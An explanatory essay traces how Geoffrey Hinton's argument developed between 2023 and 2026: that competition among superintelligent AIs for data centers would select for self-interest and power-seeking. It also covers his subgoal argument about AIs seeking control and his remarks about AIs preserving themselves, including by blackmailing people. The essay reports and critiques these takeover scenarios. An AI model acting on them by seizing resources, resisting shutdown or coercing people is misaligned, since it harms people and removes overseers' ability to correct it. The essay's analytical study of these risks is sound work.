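# Hinton's argument that competing superintelligences would be selected for power-seeking

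## What is Hinton's argument, and what must a reader know to follow it?

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist who spent about fifty years working on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI systems. Since 2023 he has warned that AI systems may become more intelligent than people and take control from them. One of his several reasons, the selection argument, borrows from evolutionary biology.

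Suppose several AIs are superintelligent, meaning much more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, and some favour their own interests a little more than others do. The more self-interested ones will take more of the data centers on which AI systems learn and run. Extra data centers make them smarter, which helps them take still more. Hinton said in a television interview that "the most competitive one wins" (BNN Bloomberg, *'50-50 chance' that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says*, 2024). People lose out no matter which AI wins.

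Hinton has never published a full version of this argument, which takes up four or five sentences in that interview. He was still making a version of it in June 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported him comparing the race between AI companies to the competition between warring bands of chimps that shaped human nature. He doesn't present the outcome as certain. In the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*, a video interview from 2023, he said that people might manage to keep smarter AIs benevolent, but that they might not.

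### Why people listened to him

Hinton began his doctorate at Edinburgh in 1972, when most AI researchers thought neural networks were a dead end. A neural network is a large set of simple computing units joined by connections, and it learns from examples through small changes to the strengths of those connections. In the rival approach, symbolic AI, programmers wrote explicit rules for a machine to reason with. In an oral history recorded with the University of Edinburgh in June 2024, Hinton recalled repeatedly promising his supervisor that he would switch to symbolic AI if he couldn't make neural networks work in another six months.

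He didn't switch. In 1986 he, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation, a method for working out how to adjust every connection at once, let a network learn useful representations of word meanings. Other people had invented the method, as Hinton told Yascha Mounk in *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*. In 2012 two of his students, Ilya Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky, built the image-recognition network AlexNet with his help, and its success brought many researchers over to neural networks. Hinton worked half time for Google from 2013 to 2023. He shared the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield.

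Hinton left Google at the end of April 2023, though not quite in protest, and the news came out on 1 May. He wrote on Twitter that he wanted to discuss the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on Google, and that Google had "acted very responsibly", according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). A year later, in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024), he said that he was 75 when he left and would have retired then anyway, and that speaking about the dangers was a further reason.

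Hinton's departure still gave him an audience that few other people with the same worry had. ChatGPT was a few months old, and many people were calling the threat to human survival science fiction. Hinton told the University of Edinburgh that he chose to concentrate on the threat for that reason. He was harder to dismiss because he had helped invent the technology and no longer had an employer to protect. Joshua Rothman, who profiled him for *The New Yorker*, attributed the attention he received to his record. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, Rothman said Hinton had believed in neural networks when nobody else thought they would work, and had turned out to be right.

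Hinton's record is a good reason to examine the argument, but it does little to support the conclusion. His record is in neural networks, while the selection argument is about what happens in a population of competing agents, a question on which he has no special standing. He has also been wrong about AI's progress. In 2016 he said that by 2021 AI would be much better than clinicians at reading medical images, and he told Thompson that this was wrong. He is also modest about his own part in the field. Jany Hejuan Zhao (2025) reports his view that without him AI would have arrived a week or two later.

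### What changed his mind in early 2023

For most of his career Hinton assumed that artificial networks would get better as they became more like brains. In early 2023 he was trying to work out how an analog computer could run a large language model (the kind of network behind ChatGPT) on 30 watts instead of megawatts. That work led him to think that digital networks have an advantage no brain can have.

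An analog network, like a brain, depends on the peculiarities of one piece of hardware, so what the network has learned is lost when that hardware dies. The connection strengths of a digital network are numbers, so anyone who has them can load them onto thousands of machines, and every copy will work exactly the same way. Nathan Gardels, editor-in-chief of the magazine *Noema*, quotes Hinton calling such a model "immortal" for this reason.

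Developers make use of this in training. They give each copy of the network a different portion of the data. Each copy works out how its connection strengths should change in order to do slightly better on its own portion, and researchers call the result a gradient. The machines then average the gradients, and every copy makes the same averaged change. If $w$ stands for the current strengths, $g_i$ for the gradient from copy $i$, $n$ for the number of copies and $\eta$ for the size of the step, the new strengths are

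$$w' = w - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(w - \eta g_i\right)$$

After the step, each copy has benefited from data that it never saw. The right-hand side is the average of the strengths that the copies would have reached had each learned alone. Combining gradients therefore gives the same result as averaging weights (another name for connection strengths) for a single step of this simple kind, but the results differ if the copies take several steps before they average. Hinton sometimes describes the first method and sometimes the second, as in the abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, which refers to averaging weights.

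People can't share knowledge the way copies of a model can. A teacher produces sentences, and a student slowly works out how to change their own brain in response. According to a report by MIT Sloan, Hinton used quantum mechanics as an example. A person who has learned it can teach it to someone else only through a long and painful process, whereas what one copy of a model learns is shared with all the others.

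This is a good explanation of why GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in March 2023, knew so many more facts than any person. It is a weaker reason to expect such systems to out-think people, because knowing more doesn't necessarily mean reasoning better. In May 2023, Hinton said in the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google* that, as far as he could tell, chatbots were not yet more intelligent than people. The sharing happens during training, and copies that answer users' questions ordinarily run on fixed connection strengths and don't pool what comes up in their conversations.

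Still, it changed his expectations. He had thought that superintelligence might take as long as a century, according to the University of Oxford's *Romanes Lecture* (2024), a notice of his public lecture there. In spring 2023 he told *MIT Technology Review*, "I have suddenly switched my views" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). By June 2024 he was giving even odds that AI would become more intelligent than people within 20 years.

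Selection requires differences between competitors, but copies of a model that pool everything they learn stay identical. The rivals in Hinton's argument must presumably be different models, or copies that have stopped sharing what they learn and drifted apart.

### Compute, subgoals and natural selection

Compute is the processing capacity, housed in data centers, on which developers train and run AI systems. More of it lets them train a network with more connections on more examples. Hinton's best evidence that this matters is the history of his own field. In the 1980s and early 1990s, backpropagation worked well enough to read ZIP codes on envelopes but was hopeless at spotting a bird in an ordinary photograph. Hinton told Mounk that researchers mainly needed a million times as much data and compute. He also notes that GPT-4 is bigger than GPT-3 and correctly answers questions that GPT-3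 got wrong, though this is weaker evidence because OpenAI changed more than the size between the two models. Hinton accepts that the enormous demand for data and processing power may limit further growth in practice. Still, his general claim that more compute has so far produced more capability is one of the safer parts of his argument.

A chatbot that seized data centers could run on more machines, which would let it do more work at once or spend longer on each problem. But for it to improve in the way that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3, somebody (perhaps the AI itself) would have to use those machines to train it further or to train a successor.

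A subgoal is a step that an agent sets itself on the way to a goal. If a traveller in Europe asks an AI to get him to North America, the AI will have the subgoal of getting him to the airport. Hinton thinks that useful agents must be able to create subgoals, and that getting more control is a subgoal that helps with almost any task. He bases a separate argument on this, the subgoal argument, which he made to Thompson and in the Edinburgh oral history without bringing in competition among AIs.

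In the subgoal argument, even an AI with no rivals may seek control, because control helps it do what its users asked. The selection argument is about a population of AIs, in which the more self-interested ones outcompete the others and come to dominate.

Natural selection in biology requires three conditions. The first is variation. Ground finches on a Galápagos island, for example, have beaks of different depths. The second is heritability, meaning that offspring tend to resemble their parents, so deep-beaked finches tend to have deep-beaked chicks. The third is differential success, meaning that the trait affects how well its bearers survive or multiply. In a drought that leaves only large, hard seeds, deep-beaked birds are more likely to survive and breed. Together, these conditions give the next generation deeper beaks on average, even though no finch was trying to bring that about.

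The process fails if any one condition is missing. For example, if a finch's beak depth depended entirely on what it ate as a chick, the drought would still kill more of the shallow-beaked birds, but the survivors' chicks would grow the same range of beaks as before the drought.

In Hinton's example from the television interview, two chatbots differ slightly in self-interest, and this difference affects how many data centers each one gets. The example includes variation and a form of success, but Hinton doesn't explain how self-interest would pass from an AI to its copies or successors, which is what heritability would have to mean here.

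### What kind of evidence the record is

Nearly all of this comes from speech. Hinton had retired from Google, wanted governments to act, and spent the following months talking to the media. Talks and interviews suit that purpose, but a speaker with only a few minutes skips premises that a journal's referees would have asked about, and words the same thought differently each time. Written statements such as the Bristol abstract are rare, so it matters a good deal how somebody turned his speech into text.

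A verbatim transcript checked against the recording is the best written evidence of what Hinton said, including any slips. Readers need such a transcript, or the recording itself, to tell whether he said that AIs "will" do something or that they "may".

Digital Watch published a software-generated transcript of the conversation with Thompson, with a disclaimer that it can't guarantee accuracy. The text contains a "Turin Prize", a "Sam Alton" (Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI) and a theory of meaning by "de Sartre", presumably the linguist Saussure. Most readers will catch those errors, but they may miss "interoperability" in a question that is clearly about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network, because both are real technical terms. The machine-written summary on the same page is even less reliable. It credits Hinton with proposing direct government funding for safety research,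 but in the transcript Thompson proposes it, and Hinton answers that he doubts the United Nations or Canada has the resources.

Edited interviews are easier to read, but it is harder to see what was changed. The Edinburgh interviewers lightly edited theirs for readability. Mounk also condensed his without marking the cuts, which can easily remove a "probably" or an "I think". An error still got through, and Hinton appears to share the credit for his backpropagation work with a "Ronald Hart", who must be Rumelhart. Quotations in news stories have a similar problem. BNN Bloomberg quotes the two-chatbots passage with an ellipsis in the middle of the crucial sentence, and a reader can't tell whether Hinton paused there or the reporter cut something.

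Of these sources, a reporter's paraphrase is the weakest evidence of Hinton's wording, and two paraphrases of his Oxford lecture of 19 February 2024 differ widely. Gardels wrote that when superintelligences compete with each other, a "survival-of-the-fittest evolutionary culling" will set in. The University of Oxford wrote that digital intelligence "does not evolve", which should make it less prone to religion and war. Both may be fair, although they seem to contradict each other, if Hinton said that AI systems did not evolve and so lack our inherited appetite for fighting, but that competition among them could change this. Gardels also combines the selection argument with the subgoal argument, writing that competing AIs reach for control by working out their "subgoals", and his text doesn't make clear whether Hinton combined the two himself. Questions like this are best checked against the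 video of the lecture, which lasts 36 minutes.

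## How did Hinton arrive at the argument between May 2023 and February 2024?

When Hinton began to warn about AI in May 2023, he was already worried about competition between companies and between countries. On 3 May, two days after *The New York Times* published its interview with him, he spoke at EmTech Digital, *MIT Technology Review*'s conference. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton thought nobody in a capitalist system can stop Google competing with Microsoft, and that the United States and China are in much the same position. This rivalry explained why people would keep building more capable AI even if stopping was the rational thing to do. Brown's account does not mention AIs competing with each other.

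He explained the danger there with the subgoal argument. People have built-in motives, such as finding food and staying alive, whereas AIs do not. But Hinton expected that someone would eventually give AIs the ability to create subgoals, and that control would very quickly become one of them. A single AI would be enough to create this danger. He thought it "quite conceivable" that humanity was a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence. He took some hope from the fact that an AI takeover would be bad for every country, which gives them all a reason to cooperate.

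The later argument starts from this contrast between people, who have built-in motives, and AIs, which don't and so must get them from something else. In Hinton's May 2023 account, a developer supplied them by letting the AI set subgoals. By February 2024, he thought competition among AIs could supply them too.

### Cambridge and the London interviews

On 25 May 2023 Hinton gave a lecture at Cambridge called "Two Paths to Intelligence". The abstract, printed in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), compares analog and digital computation and ends with the thought that digital systems "may soon be much more intelligent than us". It doesn't mention competing AIs or even control. Hinton went further in the lecture itself, where a New Statesman writer in the audience quoted him as having decided to "shout fire" without knowing what to do about it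 or which way to run.

He had been alarmed for some months by then. Roger Grosse, a colleague at the University of Toronto, told the New Statesman about a February 2023 email in which Hinton said there was a good chance of humanity ending within 20 years. The earliest version of the selection argument with a firm date came a year later, so the argument probably isn't what first alarmed him. It looks more like an extra reason for a conclusion he already held. Refuting it would leave most of his worry in place, and his confidence in the conclusion is poor evidence that the argument is good.

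On 30 May the magazine's writer visited Hinton at his house in London and objected that nobody knows whether AI models have the motives he was attributing to them. Hinton agreed that the motives of existing AIs, if they have any, are unknown, and relied instead on the subgoal argument.

He also used an example from evolution, in which the Neanderthals headed for extinction after a form of intelligence that was "ever so slightly better" appeared. He was comparing this to a contest between people and AI, so the example doesn't depend on AIs competing with each other. As in the selection argument, though, a small advantage decides the outcome. In the two-chatbots version of June 2024, which BNN Bloomberg quotes, the winner is only "slightly more self-interested" than its rival. In 2023, Hinton suggested making sure that AI always needs people.

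The University of Toronto filmed its interview in the living room of Hinton's London home, probably during the same stay. He said that people might manage to keep smarter AIs "caring much more about people than they care about themselves", and added that people aren't like that. So he was already thinking about how far an AI favours itself, the trait that matters in the selection argument. In this version, though, people either succeed or fail in keeping that trait low, and no process pushes it up. In the university's summary, he gives no reason for thinking that people might fail.

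### The thought that AIs "did not evolve"

Hinton gave a new talk at Toronto on 27 October. Its abstract repeats most of the Cambridge one almost word for word, then adds new material at the end. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the copy for a talk at MIT dated 6 November, Hinton (2023) wrote that digital intelligences are immortal and "did not evolve", and that this "should make them less susceptible to religion and wars". In the same sentence, he warned that if a superintelligence ever wanted to take control, people probably couldn't stop it. He concluded that the most urgent research question in AI is how to ensure that such systems never want to take control.

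He didn't explain the first half of the sentence. Presumably he thought immortality would make an AI less susceptible to religion, since a being that needn't fear death has less use for an afterlife, and that having no evolutionary past would make it less susceptible to war. Human ancestors competed with neighbouring groups for food, territory and mates, and a readiness to fight outsiders may have helped some of them leave more descendants. GPT-4 has no such ancestors. The words "should" and "less susceptible" suggest that Hinton's hope was modest.

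It is also weaker than it looks, partly because of a point Hinton made at EmTech, that an AI can learn to manipulate people by reading novels and Machiavelli. Evolved creatures wrote that text, so a network that learns to predict it might pick up some of their aggression as well as their methods of manipulation.

Hinton told another relevant story to Rothman (2023), in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*. In 1973 he saw a computer with two cameras and a simple robot arm try to build a toy car out of blocks. It could recognise the parts when they were separate but not when they lay in a pile, so it hit the pile and scattered them across the table. Hinton said that if a person did that, anyone would call them frustrated. The robot had no evolutionary history, and it hit the pile because that helped with its task. The lack of an evolved temper therefore removes one source of aggression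 but leaves others, including the subgoals he had been warning about since May.

In the second half of the abstract's sentence, Hinton warns that people may not get a second chance if they are wrong about what an AI wants. This warning doesn't depend on evolution, which he treats only as something that happened to humans and not to AIs. He doesn't suggest there that it could start happening to AIs later.

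This put Hinton closer to some of his critics. The New Statesman reports that in June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen was arguing that because AI isn't alive, it has no goals and doesn't want to kill anyone. Hinton's former collaborator Yoshua Bengio replied that AI safety research had shown self-preservation becoming a goal even when nobody explicitly gives it to an AI. The selection argument is a different reply, because a person can accept that AIs start out with no desire for power and still expect competition to produce one.

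Reports from Toronto show little sign of that reply. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk* quotes him as saying, "My guess is that they will take over", and reports that he hoped he was wrong. It doesn't mention rivalry among AIs in his part of the event. The closest remark came from the philosopher Jennifer Nagel, who wondered whether future AIs might find people interesting enough for the best of them to "take our side". Her question seems to assume that AIs could end up on different sides.

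According to the chapter list in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Will digital intelligence replace biological intelligence?*, the part on whether people can control a superintelligence lasts about seven and a half minutes, and the audience questions last 52 minutes. No chapter title mentions competition, but either part could easily include a remark about it.

Hinton was still making the subgoal argument when *The New Yorker* published Rothman's profile on 13 November, six months after EmTech. The caption to the opening illustration quotes him on getting more control, a "very general subgoal that helps with almost all goals". He added that nobody knows how to prevent AIs from ever wanting control.

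### The Romanes Lecture and its reporters

On 19 February 2024 Hinton gave the Romanes Lecture, the University of Oxford's annual public lecture, under the same title as the Toronto talk. This time he included competition among AIs in his argument. In response to the view that people can make AIs benevolent, he said that if AIs get into a competition with each other, "I think they'll start behaving like chimpanzees", and added, "I'm not convinced you can keep them benevolent". He also said that very smart AIs with any notion of self-preservation "may decide they're more important than us".

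Neighbouring groups of chimpanzees, which are among our closest living relatives, fight over territory, sometimes to the death. They are an example of exactly the kind of inheritance that AIs were supposed to lack, according to the abstract. Hinton hedged all of this. He qualified the point about competition with "if" and the one about chimpanzees with "I think", and on benevolence he said only that he wasn't convinced.

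Published accounts left out those hedges, and some left out the whole point. The University of Oxford's news report doesn't mention competition among AIs. Its sentence about a digital intelligence that "does not evolve" and the clause about taking control that follows it both match the autumn abstract, apart from small changes of grammar. The report's writer very likely worked at least partly from the abstract.

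Oxford's report changed Hinton's written "did not evolve" to "does not evolve". Hinton's wording describes where AIs came from and leaves open that they might evolve in future, whereas the present tense makes a general claim about AIs that rules out the selection argument. He may conceivably have used the present tense on the night, but that would have conflicted with his remark about chimpanzees in the same lecture. The change of tense accounts for most of the apparent conflict between Oxford's report and the survival-of-the-fittest contest in *Noema*.

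Gardels, who wrote the *Noema* account, also drew on the abstract. Several passages he puts in quotation marks match it closely, and one joins parts of two separate sentences. But neither the Cambridge abstract nor the autumn one mentions competing AIs, so his paragraph about them must have another source, probably the lecture. It also supplies a step that the chimpanzee remark lacks, which is that the AI that can grab the most resources will be the smartest.

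Gardels's account is good evidence that Hinton covered a topic but poor evidence of how strongly he put it. Gardels writes that a culling "will take hold", which is much firmer than Hinton's "I think they'll start". He also has Hinton conclude that "now machines are smarter than us", when the abstract says only that they may soon be.

Lofthouse (2024), in *We might be doomed, but it's not a new idea*, wrote about the lecture for Oxford's alumni two days later. He reported a threat from superintelligences that may take over, particularly if they "go up against each other in a destruction of natural resource". This keeps the conditional that Gardels dropped, but "natural resource" is odd because the AIs in Hinton's argument compete for data centers. Lofthouse's version sounds more like environmental damage from a war between machines, and it doesn't suggest that the more aggressive AIs would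 come to dominate. His article also covers a lecture on empire and extinction held an hour earlier, which may have influenced how he understood Hinton's.

The student newspaper's account, Cherwell's *“Godfather of AI” gives lecture on AI and its risks*, gives a strong form of the subgoal argument, in which an AI's ability to create subgoals would "inevitably" lead to a rise in its power. Two of these four reports mention competition among AIs, but this one and the university's news page don't, so someone who read only those two would think that Hinton had never brought it up.

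Even Gardels's version leaves it unclear which of two mechanisms Hinton had in mind. An "evolutionary culling" is selection, in which the aggressive AIs grow and the others shrink, even if no individual AI changes. But Gardels also writes that competition will "incentivize" the most intelligent systems to be the most aggressive, which describes an individual AI becoming more aggressive because it sees that aggression helps it against rivals. Hinton's own words, that AIs will "start behaving" like chimpanzees, fit the second mechanism at least as well as the first.

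An objection to one of these mechanisms may not apply to the other. If training fixes an AI's dispositions so firmly that it stays gentle whatever its rivals do, incentives won't change it, but aggressive AIs could still come to outnumber gentle ones in a population that contains both. If AIs don't pass their dispositions on to their successors, selection can't build up over generations, but every AI might still become more aggressive in response to competition. The two-chatbots version is clearer on this point because the chatbots differ in self-interest from the start.

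### How secure is the date?

The Romanes Lecture, which the University of Oxford's page dates to 19 February 2024, is the earliest firmly dated occasion on which Hinton can be shown to have made the argument, if only in outline. The evidence is his remark about chimpanzees and the accounts of two writers who heard him describe AIs competing over resources.

Hinton may have been using the argument slightly earlier. A Financial Times column from the same week, based on an interview he gave before the lecture, reports his prediction that AI models might "evolve" in dangerous ways and develop an intention to control. That could be the selection argument, but the columnist quotes only the word "evolve", which people use for any kind of gradual change, so this is weak evidence.

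In the same column, Hinton puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity in the next 20 years at 10 per cent. A year earlier, he had told Grosse there was "a good chance" of this within 20 years. The two statements are hard to compare, but they don't suggest that the selection argument made him more pessimistic.

A much earlier date is harder to rule out. The Toronto report doesn't mention competing AIs, but neither do two of the four reports from Oxford, where he certainly raised the subject. The autumn abstract also leaves out the argument, though its sentence about evolution and war would have been the natural place to add that competition might make AIs evolve. But the wording that Oxford's reporters used suggests that the same abstract went with the Romanes Lecture, where he made the point anyway. It is safe to conclude that he had the argument by February 2024. He may well have worked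 it out over the preceding winter, though that is closer to a guess. In any case, he wasn't the first to have it, since the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks had published a much fuller version in 2023.

### What happens to the earlier hope

The hope in the abstract and the fear in the lecture are compatible, because the hope only covers AIs as developers build them, before any selection. Expecting AIs to remain peaceful also requires assuming that nothing will select among them later, and the selection argument is a reason to doubt that. If Hinton is right about competition, AIs' lack of an evolutionary past gives them a better starting point than humans had but doesn't guarantee that they will stay peaceful.

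No account of the Romanes Lecture reports Hinton making this connection himself. The University of Oxford reported the hope, Gardels and Lofthouse reported the competition, and nobody reported both. The chimpanzee remark comes close to joining them, but Hinton aimed it at people who think AIs can be built to be benevolent, rather than at his own sentence about religion and wars. Oxford was still printing that sentence, and Hinton may still have been using it, in the same week that he gave the best reason not to rely on it.

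The other half of the sentence, about immortality, also bears on selection, though Hinton doesn't seem to have discussed how. A species that loses out in evolution goes extinct, but an AI that loses a contest for data centers could survive as a file. People who preferred it to the winner could start it up again if they still controlled enough computers to run it.

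## How did the wording change after February 2024?

After the Romanes Lecture, Hinton seldom repeated the selection argument. In several interviews over the next two years he gave the subgoal argument instead, and when he mentioned competition he usually meant the rivalry that stops companies and countries from slowing down. The clearest recorded version of the selection argument is from June 2024 and involves two chatbots. By 2026 the competitors he named were companies, and it isn't obvious that he was still making the same argument.

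### What he left out in the spring of 2024

On 15 March 2024, less than four weeks after the lecture, Hinton spoke to Radio New Zealand. In RNZ's *Artificial intelligence found to be 'superior to biological intelligence'* (2024), he makes the subgoal argument and gives the example of an AI that is told to get rid of climate change and might work out that the best way is to get rid of people. The article describes a power struggle between a machine and a human, and doesn't mention competition between AIs. Hinton did talk about large numbers of AIs, but as identical copies that share what they learn, "a kind of hive mind", rather than as rivals. RNZ printed only selected quotations, so he may have mentioned competing AIs on air.

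His 2024 conversation with Joel Hellermark, who runs Sana AI, lasts about 45 minutes, and Sana's *Rethinking AI's power and limits* includes a machine-made transcript. Most of the conversation is about how Hinton did his research. The only race that comes up is between China and the US. In the transcript, he says that if one country slows down, "the other countries are going to slow down". He must have meant the opposite, because in the next sentence he says that neither China nor the US will. A missing "not" could also reverse the meaning of a prediction about AIs. The dangers he names are killer robots, mass surveillance and the manipulation of public opinion, all things that people would do with AI. He doesn't discuss AIs taking control, so it isn't surprising that he leaves out the selection argument.

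More surprisingly, Hinton left the selection argument out in Geneva. On 31 May 2024, at the AI for Good summit, Nicholas Thompson asked him to explain what he had called the biggest risk from AI. According to Digital Watch's transcript, Hinton gave the subgoal argument and then extended it. An AI might eventually realise that if it controlled everything, it could give people what they want without leaving them any control, which Hinton thought was probably true. In his account, people are still being looked after at this point, and they are "done for" only if the AI decides that it is "a little bit more interested in itself than it was in the humans".

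Hinton didn't say why an AI would decide that. He could have used the selection argument to explain it, because if several AIs were competing and the more self-interested ones grew faster, no AI would need to change its mind. Three months earlier, he had told his Oxford audience that competition might make AIs behave like chimpanzees.

Thompson then worried that an AI told to get him to the airport on time might tie his hands and throw him into a car. Hinton replied that a system that intelligent should be able to avoid mistakes obviously against human interests, and that its training should make it care about those interests. Earlier in the conversation, he had said that developers can make a model empathetic by training it on data that exhibits empathy. In both answers, Hinton treats an AI's character as something its developer determines. The selection argument gives reason to doubt this,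 because a considerate AI may have to compete with a less considerate one from another developer.

Still, the omission is weak evidence that Hinton had lost confidence in the argument. He was giving short answers, and Thompson had 14 questions left with a minute to go.

### The two chatbots

Hinton gave the two-chatbots version within a month of Geneva, in a television interview with BNN Bloomberg in June 2024. That interview is the earliest source for the example. Later articles that repeat the example don't show that he was still using it when they were published.

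The example starts from self-preservation that designers build into AIs. A year later, in an interview with Steven Bartlett on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Hinton gave a reason designers might do this. A small battle robot would benefit from getting scared and running away when it meets a much more powerful one, so people will build robots that do. An army would want this because robots are expensive to replace.

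But a robot that flees isn't trying to get more of anything. To explain why self-interested AIs would compete for data centers, Hinton needs them to see extra resources as a way to stay safe or to get more of what they want. This is very close to the subgoal argument, so the two-chatbots version seems to rely partly on the subgoal argument, even though the two are separate.

Hinton then says the slightly more self-interested chatbot "will grab more data centers". The word "grab" suggests that the AI takes the data centers itself rather than waiting for a company to assign them. No chatbot could do that in June 2024, so the example is about future systems with the ability and opportunity to do so.

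In Geneva he had compared an AI's interest in itself with its interest in people. Here he compares one AI's self-interest with another's. The problem can therefore arise even if neither chatbot cares about itself more than it cares about people, as long as one is slightly more self-interested than the other. Two systems from different developers would almost certainly differ that much.

The example doesn't fully support his conclusion that people lose whichever AI wins. If both chatbots cared far more about people than about themselves, and their characters never changed, the more self-interested one would win, but it would be no more self-interested than it was at the start, and it might treat people well. For self-interest to keep rising, either new AIs must keep appearing that are slightly more self-interested than the current leader, or the contest must change the AIs in it. Hinton may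 have been assuming one of these, since evolution normally involves a long series of small changes, but his example of two chatbots includes neither.

He didn't use this version consistently even in June 2024, since his Edinburgh oral history from that month has only the subgoal argument. He seems to have had both arguments available and used whichever suited the conversation. This is another reason not to read much into a single interview that lacks one of them.

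Hinton came close to the selection argument again in a question session at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. The session was probably in 2024, though its date is less certain than those of the other talks. He described a good future in which everyone has an assistant far smarter than they are, like a very intelligent executive assistant working for a very dumb CEO. He wanted an assistant with no ego that "never wanted to have more copies of itself". Wanting more copies is the closest thing an AI could have to a drive to reproduce. If AIs could act on that drive, selection would directly favour it, because those that got themselves copied would make up a growing share of the population. But Hinton was saying what people should want from an AI, and he didn't argue that competition would rule it out.

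### Competition as an accelerator in 2025

*The Diary of a CEO* released its interview with Hinton on 16 June 2025. He discussed many dangers, from cyberattacks and engineered viruses to unemployment, and spent a good part of the interview on superintelligence. He didn't say that AIs would compete with each other or that competition would favour the selfish ones.

Hinton told the story of the dumb CEO again, this time with a bad ending in which the assistant asks herself, "why do we need him?" As in Geneva, he didn't explain why she starts to think this way. He said a superintelligence could get rid of people in so many ways that it isn't worth speculating about them, and that researchers should work on preventing it from ever wanting to.

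When Bartlett asked whether anything could slow AI down, Hinton thought, as he had at EmTech Digital in 2023, that rivalry between companies and countries ruled this out. He said that it was making development "go faster and faster". He had made a similar point in a CBS television interview in April 2025, when he said that a profit-driven arms race may be speeding up the danger (Nolan, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*). In both interviews, he described competition as affecting how soon dangerous AI arrives, but not what it is like.

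Hinton got closer to the selection argument when he explained to Bartlett why social media needs regulation. YouTube and Facebook make more money when people click, and people click on things that are "more and more extreme". The companies therefore end up with software that pushes users towards extremes, even if nobody there wants that result. His reasoning about AI itself in 2026 was very similar. He argued that a contest for profit was determining how future machines would treat people.

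The Singju Post transcript appears to misattribute at least one line to Hinton, so searching it for his words is not fully reliable. Soon after Bartlett mentions a clip of Elon Musk that he will play on screen, the transcript shows Hinton talking about the "blood, sweat and tears" he put into building companies. The line is almost certainly Musk's. This mistake is easy to spot because the content is so unlike Hinton, but a misattributed remark about AI risk would be much harder to notice.

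In August 2025 Hinton still described the danger in terms of control. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’* that Hinton wanted AI to have maternal instincts to counter its goal to "get more control".

### Companies become the competitors

In late May 2026 Hinton appeared with Hellermark again, at the Sana AI Summit in New York. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, reports that Hinton first described people as tribal, loyal to strong leaders and willing to be "extremely nasty to the other tribe", and attributed this to millions of years of competition between warring bands of chimps. Hinton then said there is now a "competitive race between companies to make the smartest possible AI", which he expected to produce "things that aren't nice beings towards us, I think".

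The remarks about companies are in quotation marks, but most of the chimpanzee passage is Lichtenberg's paraphrase. Taken literally, the passage is wrong, because people aren't descended from chimpanzees. The two species share an ancestor that lived several million years ago. It isn't clear whether Hinton or the reporter made the mistake, but it barely affects the argument, because early human groups could have competed in the same way. Anthropologists disagree about how much those groups fought and how far the fighting shaped human nature.

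He put the point about companies more sharply to the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, in an interview introduced in Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*. The interview must have come out before 18 June, because the episode's description advertises an event on that date. Hinton said that people should be designing these beings intelligently and "not letting the invisible hand of ... economic competition design them". Adam Smith used the invisible hand as an image for how people pursuing their own gain in a market can bring about a result that none of them intended. Hinton expects a bad result, though Smith mostly had good ones in mind.

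That wording comes from CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI design*, which also gives the timestamp. The quotation keeps a false start ("compet economic competition") that an editor tidying it up would probably have removed. It is better evidence of what Hinton said than anything in the chimpanzee passage.

He had been working towards this for some time. In Geneva he had said that recent events at OpenAI amounted to an experiment in which safety competed with profits, and that profits had clearly won. He admitted that the conditions were bad, because employees would soon be able to sell their shares. He later told Fortune that "short-term profits" drive the research for company owners, while researchers are driven by curiosity about the problem in front of them. Neither group is deciding what sort of being the research should produce, and his new claim in 2026 is that the race determines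 this.

Hinton thinks that competition can also change companies that start with better intentions. *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, a commentary on the Kantrowitz interview, quotes him as saying that Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI over safety concerns, is "caught in a bind". Anthropic has to raise money to compete with other companies, which makes it hard to keep to its aim of developing AI in a way that is good for people. Hinton made a similar point about AIs in the Romanes Lecture, where he suggested that competition could make benevolent ones behave badly.

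His account of self-preservation had also changed. In his June 2024 account, designers built it in. In the Kantrowitz interview, he said an AI will "create the sub-goal of continuing to exist" because it can see that it won't achieve anything if it stops existing, and that it may blackmail people to keep existing. This version is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on a designer making a questionable choice. But it supports the selection argument less than it appears to, because if every capable AI reaches the same conclusion, the AIs will differ less in how strongly they try to survive, and selection depends on those differences.

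The table sets out these appearances together with the Romanes Lecture. A dash means that nobody competes in that version.

| Date | Venue | Who competes | For what | Which trait wins | What happens to people | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 February 2024 | Romanes Lecture, Oxford | AIs | Resources, in others' accounts | Chimpanzee-like behaviour | AIs may decide that they are more important | Short verbatim quotations, otherwise paraphrase |
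| 15 March 2024 | Radio New Zealand | – | – | – | AIs may end up in charge | Quotations in an article by RNZ |
| 2024 | Sana podcast | China and the US | The lead in AI | – | Other people misuse AI against them | Machine transcript from Sana |
| 31 May 2024 | AI for Good, Geneva | – | – | – | "Done for" if an AI favours itself | Machine transcript from Digital Watch |
| June 2024 | BNN Bloomberg | Two chatbots | Data centers | Slightly more self-interest | They lose whichever AI wins | Verbatim quotation with an ellipsis |
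| 16 June 2025 | *The Diary of a CEO* | Companies and countries | Profit and national advantage | – | AI may take over, for other reasons | Full transcript from The Singju Post, with errors |
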